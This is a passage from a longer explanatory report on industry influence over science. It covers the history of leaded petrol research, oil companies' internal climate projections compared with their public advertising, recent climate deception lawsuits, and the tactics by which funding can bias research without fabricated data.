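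The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, was among the critics who pointed out that the bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate. A few months later, an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* passed on reports of "complete safety". Its author, Emery Hayhurst, was an Ohio health official and a consultant to Ethyl. *Manipulating Science, Manipulating Us* (Rosner, 2026) recounts that the journal's editors apologised for the editorial sixty years later. Rosner testifies for plaintiffs in lawsuits over lead, but he and Markowitz worked from letters in the US National Archives, which anyone can check.

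### The 1925 conference

The Surgeon General brought industry, labour and public health experts together in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. He wanted the companies to prove the additive harmless before they sold it.

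Robert Kehoe, a young physician whom GM had hired the year before, said the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show an actual hazard to the public, but they would not give up something so valuable "on the basis of opinion". Most of the public health officials agreed that a ban required proof. They had little evidence of their own, because the companies or their partners at the Bureau of Mines had produced most of the data.

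Ethyl suspended sales that month while a committee of outside experts investigated. The committee examined 252 men in Ohio. It compared 77 drivers and 57 garage workers who used leaded petrol with 36 drivers and 21 garage workers who did not, and with 61 men from factories full of lead dust. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, as long as its sale and use were regulated.

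A study like this could detect men who were already ill but not slow harm, because the drivers had used the fuel for about two years at most. It also provided no evidence about children. The committee knew its evidence was thin, warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease, and urged Congress to fund the Public Health Service to continue the work.

The government never funded further studies. Kehoe argued that since the committee had found no immediate danger, they should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned", and the Public Health Service agreed. Letting the industry fund the research was probably the most consequential decision in the whole affair, though it may have looked like a sensible way to save public money at the time. Sales resumed in 1926.

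### Kehoe's argument

Kehoe became director of the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and medical director of Ethyl. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reports that the lead industry built and equipped the laboratory, financed most of its research and paid Kehoe's salary, except for one dollar a year from the university. Kehoe told the university's president that his laboratory was "the only source of new information" on safe levels of lead.

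He began with the claim that lead in the body is natural. Rocks, soil and plants all contain some, so people have always swallowed it, and in a 1960 lecture, *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease*, he called its presence in human tissue "inevitable". He also had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years, and concluded that the body usually reaches an equilibrium, getting rid of about as much lead as it takes in.

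Next he argued for a threshold below which lead does no harm. He reported that young children did not develop lead poisoning if their blood contained less than 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams. Ordinary people had much less than that, so he concluded that they were safe. But he counted only poisoning that a doctor could recognise from symptoms, so a child who learned a little more slowly because of lead would not have counted.

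The last part was the rule he had proposed in 1925, that critics must prove harm before anyone restricts the product. The rule sounds scientific, and some version of it is reasonable for a trivial risk. But the companies also controlled the research, so the evidence that could have ended their sales had to come from a laboratory they funded, and the rule protected them almost completely. Nriagu quotes a defender of leaded petrol who still argued in 1975 that ignorance of lead's effects justified more research but not strict limits.

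### The contaminated control groups

Kehoe's first claim depended on finding people whom industry had not exposed to lead. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes the two groups Kehoe used. The first was workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyl lead but worked in the same contaminated building. After critics objected, Kehoe went to a farming village in Mexico and tested the people, their food, water and soil. He found lead in the villagers too, and took this as proof that lead was a normal part of the body. But the villagers cooked and ate with lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe had measured the lead in their dishes but did not think it mattered much.

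His laboratory made the problem worse. Its air, instruments and chemicals all contained lead, which raised the reading for every sample.

Suppose people would naturally have 0.0025 parts per million of lead in their blood, a contaminated control group has 0.20, and city drivers have 0.25. A researcher who compares the drivers with the controls would find only a quarter more lead than "normal", even though the drivers have 100 times the natural amount. More subjects or more careful statistics would not reveal the mistake, because the controls are contaminated too.

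Few people were in a position to notice the harm. The companies had most of the money for research on lead, and some outsiders were threatened. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children with a history of lead poisoning. Kovarik writes that industry officials offered Byers research support and threatened to sue when he refused it. His research did not continue.

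### Patterson's measurements

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who was trying to work out the age of the Earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the types of lead in a meteorite can show how old it is. But Patterson kept finding far more lead in his samples than theory predicted, because it was getting in from the air, the water, his chemicals and even his own hair.

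To keep stray lead out of his samples, Patterson built a laboratory with filtered air, purified chemicals and masked staff. He could then measure much smaller amounts of lead than Kehoe could, and he began to examine seawater, snow and air. *Lead*, a summary Caltech published in October 1965, describes a comparison of lead isotopes, atoms of different weights whose proportions vary with the lead's origin. The proportions were identical in Los Angeles air, petrol from San Diego and snow high on a remote Californian mountain, but different in lead that had settled on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric times.

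In September 1965, Patterson published estimates of how much lead people absorbed each day and how much they would have absorbed before industrialization.

| Source of lead | Natural (micrograms a day) | Typical in 1965 (micrograms a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 in cities, 1 in the countryside |
| Tobacco | none | 10, for one and a half packs a day |

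By these figures, a non-smoking city dweller absorbed about 30 times the natural amount of lead. Patterson estimated that the average American's body contained about 100 times the natural level. Average blood lead was 0.25 parts per million, and the accepted threshold for poisoning was 0.5 to 0.8. Kehoe saw this gap as a margin of safety. If Patterson was right, the threshold was at least 200 times the blood level people had evolved with, but only two or three times the average American's.

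A weakness of the estimate was that Patterson had no uncontaminated people to measure, so he inferred the natural level from the amounts of similar metals in the body and the environment. His later tests of ancient mummies, deep-sea tuna and Greenland ice supported the estimate, and the review *Animal Models of Childhood Exposure to Lead or Manganese* now puts the increase over pre-industrial levels at more than 50 to 500 times. He had less evidence of harm. He wrote that Americans were suffering "severe chronic lead insult" because he reasoned that a poison at 100 times its natural level was unlikely to be harmless.

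Kehoe was one of the journal's reviewers. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology but recommended publication, apparently so that other scientists could see how wrong the paper was.

Patterson told Needleman in a 1992 letter that representatives of Ethyl had visited him and tried to buy him out with research money. He lectured them on how future scientists would show that they were poisoning people. Afterwards, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew his contracts, and some Caltech trustees tried to have him fired. This is Patterson's own account, written decades later, and the timing doesn't prove that the visit was why he lost the contracts. He found other funders and kept his job.

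### The Senate hearing and the first limits

Kehoe and Patterson both testified in June 1966 before Edmund Muskie's Senate subcommittee on pollution. City air then contained at least 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre. That looked very clean to Kehoe, whose experiments had led him to regard about 100 micrograms as safe. Patterson estimated that natural air had contained 0.0005 micrograms, so he saw city air as about 2,000 times dirtier than it should have been.

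Kehoe also testified that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen despite growing traffic. Needleman points out that the early measurements came more often from industrial sites, which could explain the apparent decline. Patterson cited a separate monitoring network that showed an increase. Muskie asked whether other doctors agreed that lead was harmless below the level of poisoning. Kehoe doubted that many would be as certain as he was, but said he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive". That was probably true, and largely a result of who had paid for research since 1925.

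The hearing made the disagreement public but did not settle it. To advise the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the National Academy of Sciences set up a panel that left out Patterson and relied on industry employees to draft parts of its report. A DuPont scientist wrote the section on the epidemiology of lead in adults. In 1972 the panel found no conclusive evidence that air with less than 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre raised the amount in people's blood. The EPA proposed health-based limits that year, but the official in charge had trouble finding scientists who would publicly support them, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*.

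A change in car design helped the regulators. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cars to emit far less of several pollutants other than lead, and GM's preferred solution was the catalytic converter, which lead ruins. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and no longer profited from the lead additive. New cars began to need unleaded petrol in 1975.

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead in petrol gradually. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, but the full appeals court reversed that decision in 1976. It held that the law was precautionary and did not require the agency to prove actual harm before acting. Half a century after Kehoe proposed that those who alleged harm must prove it, the ruling overturned his rule. Lead was being phased out of American petrol before researchers had agreed on what small doses did to children.

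### Needleman's study of children's teeth

Blood tests are a poor guide to a child's past exposure, so Needleman and his colleagues collected baby teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren. In March 1979, *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* compared 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. The high-lead children scored significantly lower on a standard intelligence test and did worse on measures of attention and speech processing. None of 39 other variables could explain the differences. According to the public health blog The Pump Handle, the two groups were similar in race, birth weight and parents' IQ, but teachers' ratings of the children's classroom behaviour differed markedly between them.

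In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating the data, and an EPA advisory council eventually dismissed the charge. The accusations returned in 1991, when the National Institutes of Health asked Needleman's employer, the University of Pittsburgh, to hold an inquiry. Kovarik traces the suggestion to a law firm that represented Ethyl.

Some of the criticism had substance. Newsweek's *Lead, Lies and Data Tape* reported that the Pittsburgh panel found no fabrication but a lack of rigour in how Needleman had selected children for the study. The panel also called his statistical model "questionable". The psychologists Sandra Scarr and Claire Ernhart argued that the effect on IQ would disappear in a model that accounted for each child's age. The university then began a full investigation, and agreed to open hearings after Needleman sued, according to Education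 Week (1992).

The federal Office of Research Integrity closed the case in 1994, finding errors in the published accounts of the work but no scientific misconduct (Education Week, *Health Column*, 1994). Kovarik calls this outcome a vindication of Needleman's methods, which is too generous. Replication by researchers in other countries is better evidence for the 1979 result. The inquiry was still hard on Needleman, who told Goodman in *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds* that he had "no original ideas" during it.

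### The phase-out and the harm

American petrol contained an average of 2.2 grams of lead per gallon in 1973. The limit fell to 0.1 grams in January 1986, and the United States banned the remaining sales for road vehicles in 1996. The European Community banned most leaded petrol in 2000. The additive maker Associated Octel was still using Kehoe's first claim in 1995, when, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium, it described lead as a naturally occurring toxin, like alcohol, sugar and salt.

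Governments agreed on a worldwide phase-out at a 2002 summit in South Africa. A partnership that the environmental group NRDC helped form began the work in sub-Saharan Africa, according to NRDC's *Getting the Lead Out of Gasoline Around the Globe*. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

Nobody can count the victims of leaded petrol precisely, because lead adds to the risk of common conditions such as heart disease and stroke. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (2022) attributes millions of premature deaths worldwide to leaded petrol, as well as widespread loss of IQ. The Nation (2000) gave an older estimate that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures between 1927 and 1987.

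The number of children affected depends on what counts as toxic, and officials have repeatedly lowered that level. In 1972 the Surgeon General set the standard for lead poisoning in children at 40 micrograms per decilitre of blood. It fell to 25 in 1985 and to 10 in the early 1990s, and researchers now know of no safe level. The average level in American children was 15 in 1978, which would count as lead poisoning by the early 1990s standard, and had fallen to 3.6 by the mid-1990s.

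## What did oil companies know about global warming, and what did they say?

Universities and government agencies did most of the research on climate change and published it. Oil companies never had the control over climate science that the lead industry had over lead research, most of which it paid for. The oil companies kept up with the science, and Exxon's scientists contributed to it. Yet from 1980 until at least the early 2010s, trade groups and some of the largest companies told the public that the science was too uncertain to justify much action.

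### Warnings to the trade association

In 1954, scientists at Caltech privately told the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main trade association of the US oil industry, that fossil fuels were probably making carbon dioxide build up in the atmosphere. In 1959, Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, warned oil executives at a Columbia University conference of warming "sufficient to melt the ice cap and submerge New York". The researcher Geoffrey Supran quoted this warning in his 2024 testimony to the Senate Budget Committee. The historian Benjamin Franta writes in The Conversation that he found a transcript of the speech in a Delaware archive.

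In 1968 two Stanford Research Institute scientists hired by the API wrote that significant temperature changes were "almost certain to occur by the year 2000" if fossil fuel use kept growing. They thought the damage could be severe and urged the industry to develop ways of controlling carbon dioxide. According to Inside Climate News' *CO2’s Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry’s Radar*, they said the gas deserved as much concern as smog and soot.

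According to *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming* (Franta, 2021), the API set up a task force in 1979 to follow climate science after receiving such advice. In February 1980, John Laurmann, an engineer at Stanford, showed the group a forecast of 1°C of warming by 2005, which would be "barely noticeable". He expected "major economic consequences" at 2.5°C in 2038 and "globally catastrophic effects" at 5°C in 2067. Laurmann overestimated the rate of warming. His forecast implies about 0.45°C per decade between 2005 and 2038, more than twice the average rate that Exxon's scientists projected.

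Six months after the briefing, the API published a booklet that argued for burning more coal and making synthetic fuel from it. The API conceded that some scientists expected carbon dioxide to warm the planet, but said others were "more sanguine" and cited the astronomer Carl Sagan as seeing a cooling effect that would counteract the warming. Sagan and two colleagues had written that deforestation and spreading deserts might cool the Earth by another 1°C by the end of the next century, which would offset only part of the warming.

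Franta argues that this moves the start of organised disinformation on climate from 1989 back to 1980. The API did misrepresent Sagan, but a passage in a policy booklet is minor compared with the campaigns of the 1990s. Franta has also worked as a consulting expert on climate lawsuits, where an earlier date could help the plaintiffs.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

In July 1977 the Exxon scientist James Black told the company's management committee that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than it had been for at least 150,000 years. Exxon staff wrote in 1979 that current trends in fuel use would "cause dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050", though they also noted "great uncertainty" in the climate models. According to Franta, the staff thought avoiding these effects would mean leaving more than 80% of recoverable fossil fuels in the ground.

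A 1982 briefing for managers, marked proprietary, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. It reported no unambiguous evidence that warming had begun and projected that warming would not be detectable before 1995. These positions are compatible, and many outside scientists held both at the time.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications for temperature projections that included the carbon dioxide levels they were based on. They found 16 projections in 12 documents: seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five published papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the projections, usually with academic co-authors, and had taken the other four from outside research.

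Supran and colleagues compared each projection with measured temperatures from its publication until 2019, or until the projection ended. They counted it as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and measured warming included zero. Ten of the 16 projections met this standard, two overestimated the warming, and four underestimated it.

A forecaster can understand the climate perfectly and still fail this test, because people may burn more or less fuel than expected. A second test therefore measured warming relative to radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre. When a document gave only carbon dioxide levels, the forcing came from a standard formula:

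forcing = 5.35 × ln(later CO₂ ÷ starting CO₂)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.7, so a projection's implied warming for a doubling is 3.7 × warming ÷ forcing. Suppose a scientist expected carbon dioxide to rise from 340 to 440 parts per million and the planet to warm by 0.83°C. The forcing would be 1.38 and the implied warming for a doubling would be about 2.2°C. If carbon dioxide then reached only 410 parts per million and the planet warmed by 0.60°C, the forcing would be 1.00 and the implied warming would again be about 2.2°C. The scientist would have overestimated the temperature rise by more than a third, but only because emissions grew more slowly than expected.

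Twelve of the 16 projections passed this test. Supran and colleagues repeated both tests counting each graph or table once, however many emissions scenarios it contained. Counted this way, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 passed the second. Their headline result, that 63 to 83% of the projections were accurate, is the range across these four pass rates.

They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of predicting no change. If the planet warms by 0.20°C per decade, a forecast of no change is wrong by 0.20°C and a forecast of 0.25°C is wrong by 0.05°C. The second error is a quarter of the first, so the 0.25°C forecast scores 75%. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one worse than predicting no change scores below zero. The 16 projections averaged 67% on both tests, and those from the company's own models averaged 72% and 75%. The earliest,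 which Black showed in 1977, scored below zero because it predicted far too much warming.

On average, the company's projections implied warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04. The average for 18 academic and government projections published between 1970 and 2007 was 0.19°C, give or take 0.03, and their skill score was 69%. Two of those 18 were also among the company's 16, but leaving them out made almost no difference.

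The 16 projections are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because 11 came from just two models, both of which academics had helped to develop. Five of the 12 documents were also public, and the most accurate projection, which scored 99%, appeared in a 1985 report for the US Department of Energy. So Exxon had no secret proof, but it knew about as much as outside scientists did, which is enough to judge its later public statements by. In 2015, for example, its chief executive Rex Tillerson said that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between 450 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, because the models "simply are not that good". Exxon's 1982 projection had put the difference at 1.3°C.

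### What the companies told the public

In 1988 an Exxon employee wrote in an internal memo that the company should "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. The next year oil, coal and car companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition to lobby on climate policy. In the early 1990s the coalition told legislators and journalists that the role of greenhouse gases in climate change was "not well understood", as Andrew Revkin reported in the *New York Times* in 2009.

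The coalition's own scientific advisers disagreed. In 1995 Leonard Bernstein of Mobil and others drafted a primer on climate science for its members. They reviewed the main contrarian arguments, including the claim that changes in the Sun explained the warming, and concluded that contrarians had no "convincing arguments against the conventional model" of warming from greenhouse gases (quoted in Supran and Oreskes, 2017, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*). According to Revkin, the coalition's operating committee had this part removed before the primer went out. William O'Keefe, one of the coalition's leaders, told him that they had not known of any gap between the advisers' views and the public campaign, which is hard to believe of the people who asked for the cut.

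In December 1997 governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that required rich countries to limit their emissions. A few months later a small group convened by the API, including staff from Exxon and Chevron, drafted a plan to turn American opinion against it. They wrote that they would achieve victory when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science". They proposed to recruit and train five scientists who were not already prominent in the debate, and they budgeted about $6 million. One member of the group came from The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which Philip Morris had helped to create five years earlier. The *New York Times* obtained the plan and reported it in April 1998. It is unclear how much of the plan was carried out.

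The newspaper advertisements are better evidence because they certainly ran. From 1972 Mobil bought space every Thursday on the opinion page of the *New York Times* for advertisements that looked like editorials. In 1997, shortly before the Kyoto conference, Mobil told readers that climate science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". In 2000, the year after Exxon and Mobil merged, ExxonMobil ran an advertisement called "Unsettled Science", with a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, a part of the North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who had produced the data, called this use of his data "very misleading" because the temperatures did not represent the planet as a whole.

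Supran and Oreskes compared 36 such advertisements from 1989 to 2004 with 151 other documents from the companies. They recorded whether each document acknowledged that the climate was warming and that people were the cause.

| Kind of document | Number that took a position | Share that accepted human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 20 | 80% |
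| Other publications | 35 | 66% |
| Newspaper advertisements | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertisements that took a position, 81% expressed only doubt. The 80% figure for internal documents needs more care, because Supran and Oreskes excused doubts that were reasonable at the time. They allowed doubt about whether the planet was warming until 1990, and about whether people were responsible until 1995. Without that allowance, only 3 of 18 internal documents accepted human-caused warming without expressing doubt, while 11 mixed acceptance with doubt and 4 expressed only doubt. The allowance is fair, since outside scientists had the same doubts, but the memos were more hedged than the 80% figure suggests. It does little to excuse the advertisements, because nine of those that expressed doubt ran in 1997 alone, after both cutoffs.

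ExxonMobil denies that it suppressed research, and points to more than 50 peer-reviewed papers by its scientists. Supran and Oreskes agree that those scientists kept pace with climate science and contributed to it, but criticize what the company told the public. Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, replied for the company in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020). He objected that their study had examined less than 3% of the available advertisements and had not clearly distinguished Exxon, which did much of the research, from Mobil, which ran the advertisements before the merger.

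Supran and Oreskes then searched 1,448 advertisements and found that very few took any position on climate change. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that did, 28 (72%) expressed only doubt. From 1972 to 2009, 31 of 61 did so, or about half. From 2005 onwards, ExxonMobil's advertisements more often implicitly accepted global warming by discussing ways to cut emissions, but they hardly ever stated that people were causing it.

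Swarup's point about the two companies has some merit, because a memo in Exxon's files can't show what Mobil knew. But Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, cite a 1983 Mobil report that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C. Bernstein, a Mobil employee, also helped write the 1995 primer, and Mobil ran the most advertisements doubting global warming two years later. In 2000, after the merger, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, still wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused "any significant global warming".

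Both sides have conflicts of interest. Swarup relied on a critical review that ExxonMobil had hired an academic to write, and did not mention the payment. Supran and Oreskes received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, and both have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell shares in those companies. For the 2017 study, one of them classified all the documents and both classified a random sample of 36. They agreed on the overall position of 89% of the sample. Readers can check the quotations, and a few debatable classifications could not explain the gap between 83% and 12%.

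### Which interval grew longer?

The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 to assess the research, are a convenient way to date the scientific consensus. In 1990 the IPCC was certain that greenhouse gases would warm the planet, but could not yet tell whether people had caused the warming so far. In 1995 it reported a "discernible human influence on global climate". In 2001 it found stronger evidence that people had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. ExxonMobil's principal climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, helped write the 2001 summary for policymakers.

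Surveys of the scientific literature are consistent with those dates. In 2004 Oreskes checked the abstracts of 928 papers published between 1993 and 2003 and found none that disputed human-caused warming. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues examined almost 12,000 abstracts. About a third took a position, and 97% of those agreed that people were warming the planet.

Exxon's own forecasts are a way to test whether industry delayed the scientific consensus. In 11 documents written between 1979 and 1985, the company's scientists estimated when human-caused warming would first stand out from natural fluctuations. Supran and colleagues put the median estimate at 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995, at the early end of that range, that it had detected a human influence on the climate. Scientists therefore agreed about as soon as Exxon's researchers had expected the evidence to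 allow, which leaves little room for a delay.

Americans were much slower to recognize the scientific consensus. A Gallup poll found in 1997 that 48% of Americans thought most scientists believed global warming was occurring. The figure rose to 61% in 2001 and 65% in 2006, then fell to 52% in 2010. In the April 2026 survey by Yale and George Mason, 25 years after the IPCC's 2001 report, it was 54%. The two polls worded their questions differently, so small differences between their results mean little.

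It's hard to say how much of that gap the companies caused. Perceived consensus rose during the years when Mobil and ExxonMobil ran most of their doubtful advertisements. It fell after 2008, when the advertisements had softened. The fall came during a recession and after hackers released climate scientists' emails. Politicians also spread doubt, as did journalists who gave dissenters equal space. The petition experiments described earlier suggest that material like this misleads people about what scientists think, but they cannot show how much of the national figure is due to industry.

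Governments were also slow to act, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. But replacing fossil fuels would have been expensive even if every voter had known what scientists thought, so the length of the delay is weak evidence of what caused it.

Doubt may also have affected climate scientists. In *Seepage* (2015), Stephan Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues argue that researchers adopted some of their critics' language without accepting their conclusions. Their main example is the "pause" or "hiatus", a period of slower surface warming after 1998 that contrarians had publicised as evidence that global warming had stopped. Climate scientists then wrote many papers to explain the "hiatus", although Lewandowsky and colleagues consider it an ordinary fluctuation like others already in the record. They suggest that scientists may have feared seeming alarmist or overestimated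 how many people shared the contrarians' view.

It is easy to show that the wording changed, but hard to show why. John Fyfe and colleagues replied in 2016 that the slowdown was real and that studying it had taught scientists about natural variability, which is a good reason to write papers about it. The doubt also did not weaken the main conclusion. In its 2013 report, the IPCC discussed the "hiatus" at some length but still called it extremely likely that people had caused most of the warming since 1950, a stronger verdict than in any of its earlier reports.

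### The lawsuits

ExxonMobil won the first major American trial over its statements about climate change. New York's attorney general had accused it of misleading investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. In December 2019 Justice Barry Ostrager found that the state had not proved the company made any material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. He wrote that this was a securities fraud case, not a climate change case. The verdict therefore did not settle whether the company had deceived the public about the science.

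Cities, counties and states have since pressed that question in other courts. *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'* (Yoder, 2026) reported in July that scores of cases were moving closer to trial, including one over a wrongful death. On 5 October 2026, the US Supreme Court heard arguments in a suit that the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, brought against ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018. The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026).

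The companies argue that only federal law can govern emissions that cross state borders, and the Trump administration supports them. Boulder's lawyer replied that the case was about deception, not emissions. Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, reports that several justices doubted the companies' broadest constitutional argument, but that Justice Brett Kavanaugh saw a "wall of precedents" against states in pollution disputes. The court could also decide it's too early to hear the case, which would send it back to Colorado. Justice Samuel Alito has recused himself, so a 4–4 split is possible. The court had not issued a ruling by early December.

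Other courts have not waited. Multnomah County (2026) is suing oil companies and trade associations for more than $51 billion. On 2 November 2026 an Oregon judge, Adele Ridenour, rejected all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss the suit. She accepted the distinction Boulder's lawyer had drawn, reasoning that the county was suing over alleged misrepresentations and failures to warn. She has not yet ruled on whether the companies deceived anyone.

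The lawsuits may matter to historians whatever the verdicts, because they can make internal documents public. All but two of the 32 internal documents that Supran and Oreskes studied date from before the IPCC's 1990 report, so there is almost no internal record from the years when most of the advertisements ran. Tobacco litigation filled the same kind of gap. Kusnetz (2026) reported in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* that the Massachusetts attorney general filed previously undisclosed documents about ExxonMobil's internal deliberations in October 2026. If the Supreme Court stops the other cases, plaintiffs will lose their best means of obtaining more documents.

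## How can funding bias research when nobody falsifies data?

A company can bias research even if every published number is correct, by influencing which questions researchers ask, how they try to answer them and which answers anyone hears about. Industry-funded researchers do sometimes invent results. The tobacco companies' Center for Indoor Air Research paid for a study which concluded that good ventilation could keep the air clean despite moderate smoking. According to Bero, a congressional subcommittee found that someone had altered and fabricated the data. But companies rarely need fraud, and it is risky because one unhappy colleague can expose it.

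In *The Science for Profit Model*, Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021) used 68 papers, books and reports to list these methods across eight industries: alcohol, chemicals and manufacturing, mining and other extraction, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, pharmaceuticals and medical technology, and tobacco. They sorted the methods into five broad strategies, which they divided into 19 narrower strategies and 64 specific tactics. The five are skewing which studies exist, skewing how people interpret them, spreading favourable messages, changing how officials use evidence, and making the industry look trustworthy. They found evidence of all 19 narrower strategies in the tobacco industry, 18 in chemicals and manufacturing, and 10 in gambling.

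Legg and colleagues acknowledge that these counts partly reflect which industries have had to release their files in lawsuits. They also looked only for literature on corporate influence, so their list can't show how often companies use a tactic, how often it works, or how many companies fund research without trying to influence it.

### From the question to the result

An industry can avoid a damaging result by steering research away from questions that might produce it, even if every study is sound. The sugar industry gained access to an expert panel at the US National Institute of Dental Research and used it to push the government's research towards ways of preventing tooth decay that did not involve eating less sugar.

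A company that studies a possible harm can choose a design that is unlikely to find it, such as a comparison that favors its product. R.J. Reynolds originated and largely controlled the 16 Cities Study, which measured how much secondhand smoke people were exposed to. According to Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, the researchers pooled workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not. Suppose the smoke level is 10 units in offices that allow smoking, 1 in offices that ban it and 8 in smokers' homes. If half of all offices ban smoking, the average office has a level of 5.5, which is lower than the level in a smoker's home. But the offices that a ban would change have a level of 10, which is higher. A drug company can get a similar advantage by testing its product against too low a dose of a rival drug.

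A study can also miss a real harm because it is too small or too short. In the Velanol example, 70 of 10,000 carpet fitters developed liver cancer over thirty years, against 20 of 10,000 other workers. If the manufacturer studied only 500 workers from each group, it would expect three or four cases among the fitters and one among the others. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. This study would miss that threshold more than nine times in ten. A five-year study would probably find even less, because many cancers take decades to appear. In either case, the manufacturer could truthfully announce that it had found no significant increase in cancer.

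Researchers also choose which outcome to measure, called the endpoint. Many drug trials use a surrogate endpoint, such as cholesterol, in place of something patients care about, such as heart attacks. A drug can improve the surrogate without making anyone live longer. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (2017) reports that trials with for-profit funding were more likely to favour the treatment, mainly because for-profit drug trials used surrogate endpoints.

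Researchers still have choices to make after they collect the data. One study found an association between lung cancer and beryllium, a metal that weapons makers use. Consultants paid by the industry reanalysed the data with different settings, and the increase in lung cancer was no longer statistically significant. The industry then used the new analysis to counter evidence of harm. A result can lose statistical significance when the probability of getting it by chance rises from 4% to 6%, even though the evidence is nearly as strong.

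### From the result to the reader

A company may be able to keep unwelcome results private. Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany in 1970 and hired a Swedish professor, Ragnar Rylander, to coordinate it. He reported the findings to executives in the United States, who decided which to release. According to Bero, the laboratory did not publish its evidence that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. It did publish a study suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea. Gambling companies have secured similar control by requiring scientists to sign away their right to publish.

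Withholding results is especially effective when a company runs many studies. Suppose two antidepressants work equally well and the maker of one runs 24 trials comparing them. By chance, about 12 will favour each drug. If the company publishes all 12 trials that favour its drug and only 2 of the others, doctors will see it win 12 times out of 14. Running one's own studies and publishing only or mostly the favourable ones is called biased production. Publishing the same trial more than once can exaggerate the evidence further. Researchers published one trial of the antipsychotic Risperdal in six journals under different authors' names, so an unwary reader could have counted it six times.

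A company can also publicise other people's results selectively, choosing those that suit it. Opioid makers relied heavily on this selective sharing. Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024), in *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, found 3,666 industry documents that cited one or more of just 15 articles to support five inaccurate claims, including that opioids are rarely addictive. One of the 15 was a one-paragraph letter from 1980 about addiction among hospital patients, which did not make clear how long anyone had followed them. Purdue, which made OxyContin, gave its sales staff a template that cited the letter to reassure doctors and misdescribed how long the patients had taken opioids. Even an accurate citation would have misled doctors, since a short course of opioids in hospital reveals little about years of use at home.

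Distraction research is subtler because the company pays for new and often excellent work. Coca-Cola funded research on the benefits of exercise for weight and diet-related disease, according to Northeastern University. Exercise does have these benefits, but someone who learns that inactivity causes weight gain has an explanation for rising obesity and less reason to suspect soft drinks. Freeborn and O'Connor (2024) argue in *Industrial Distraction* that accurate research can mislead even rational people in this way, by changing their view of what causes what.

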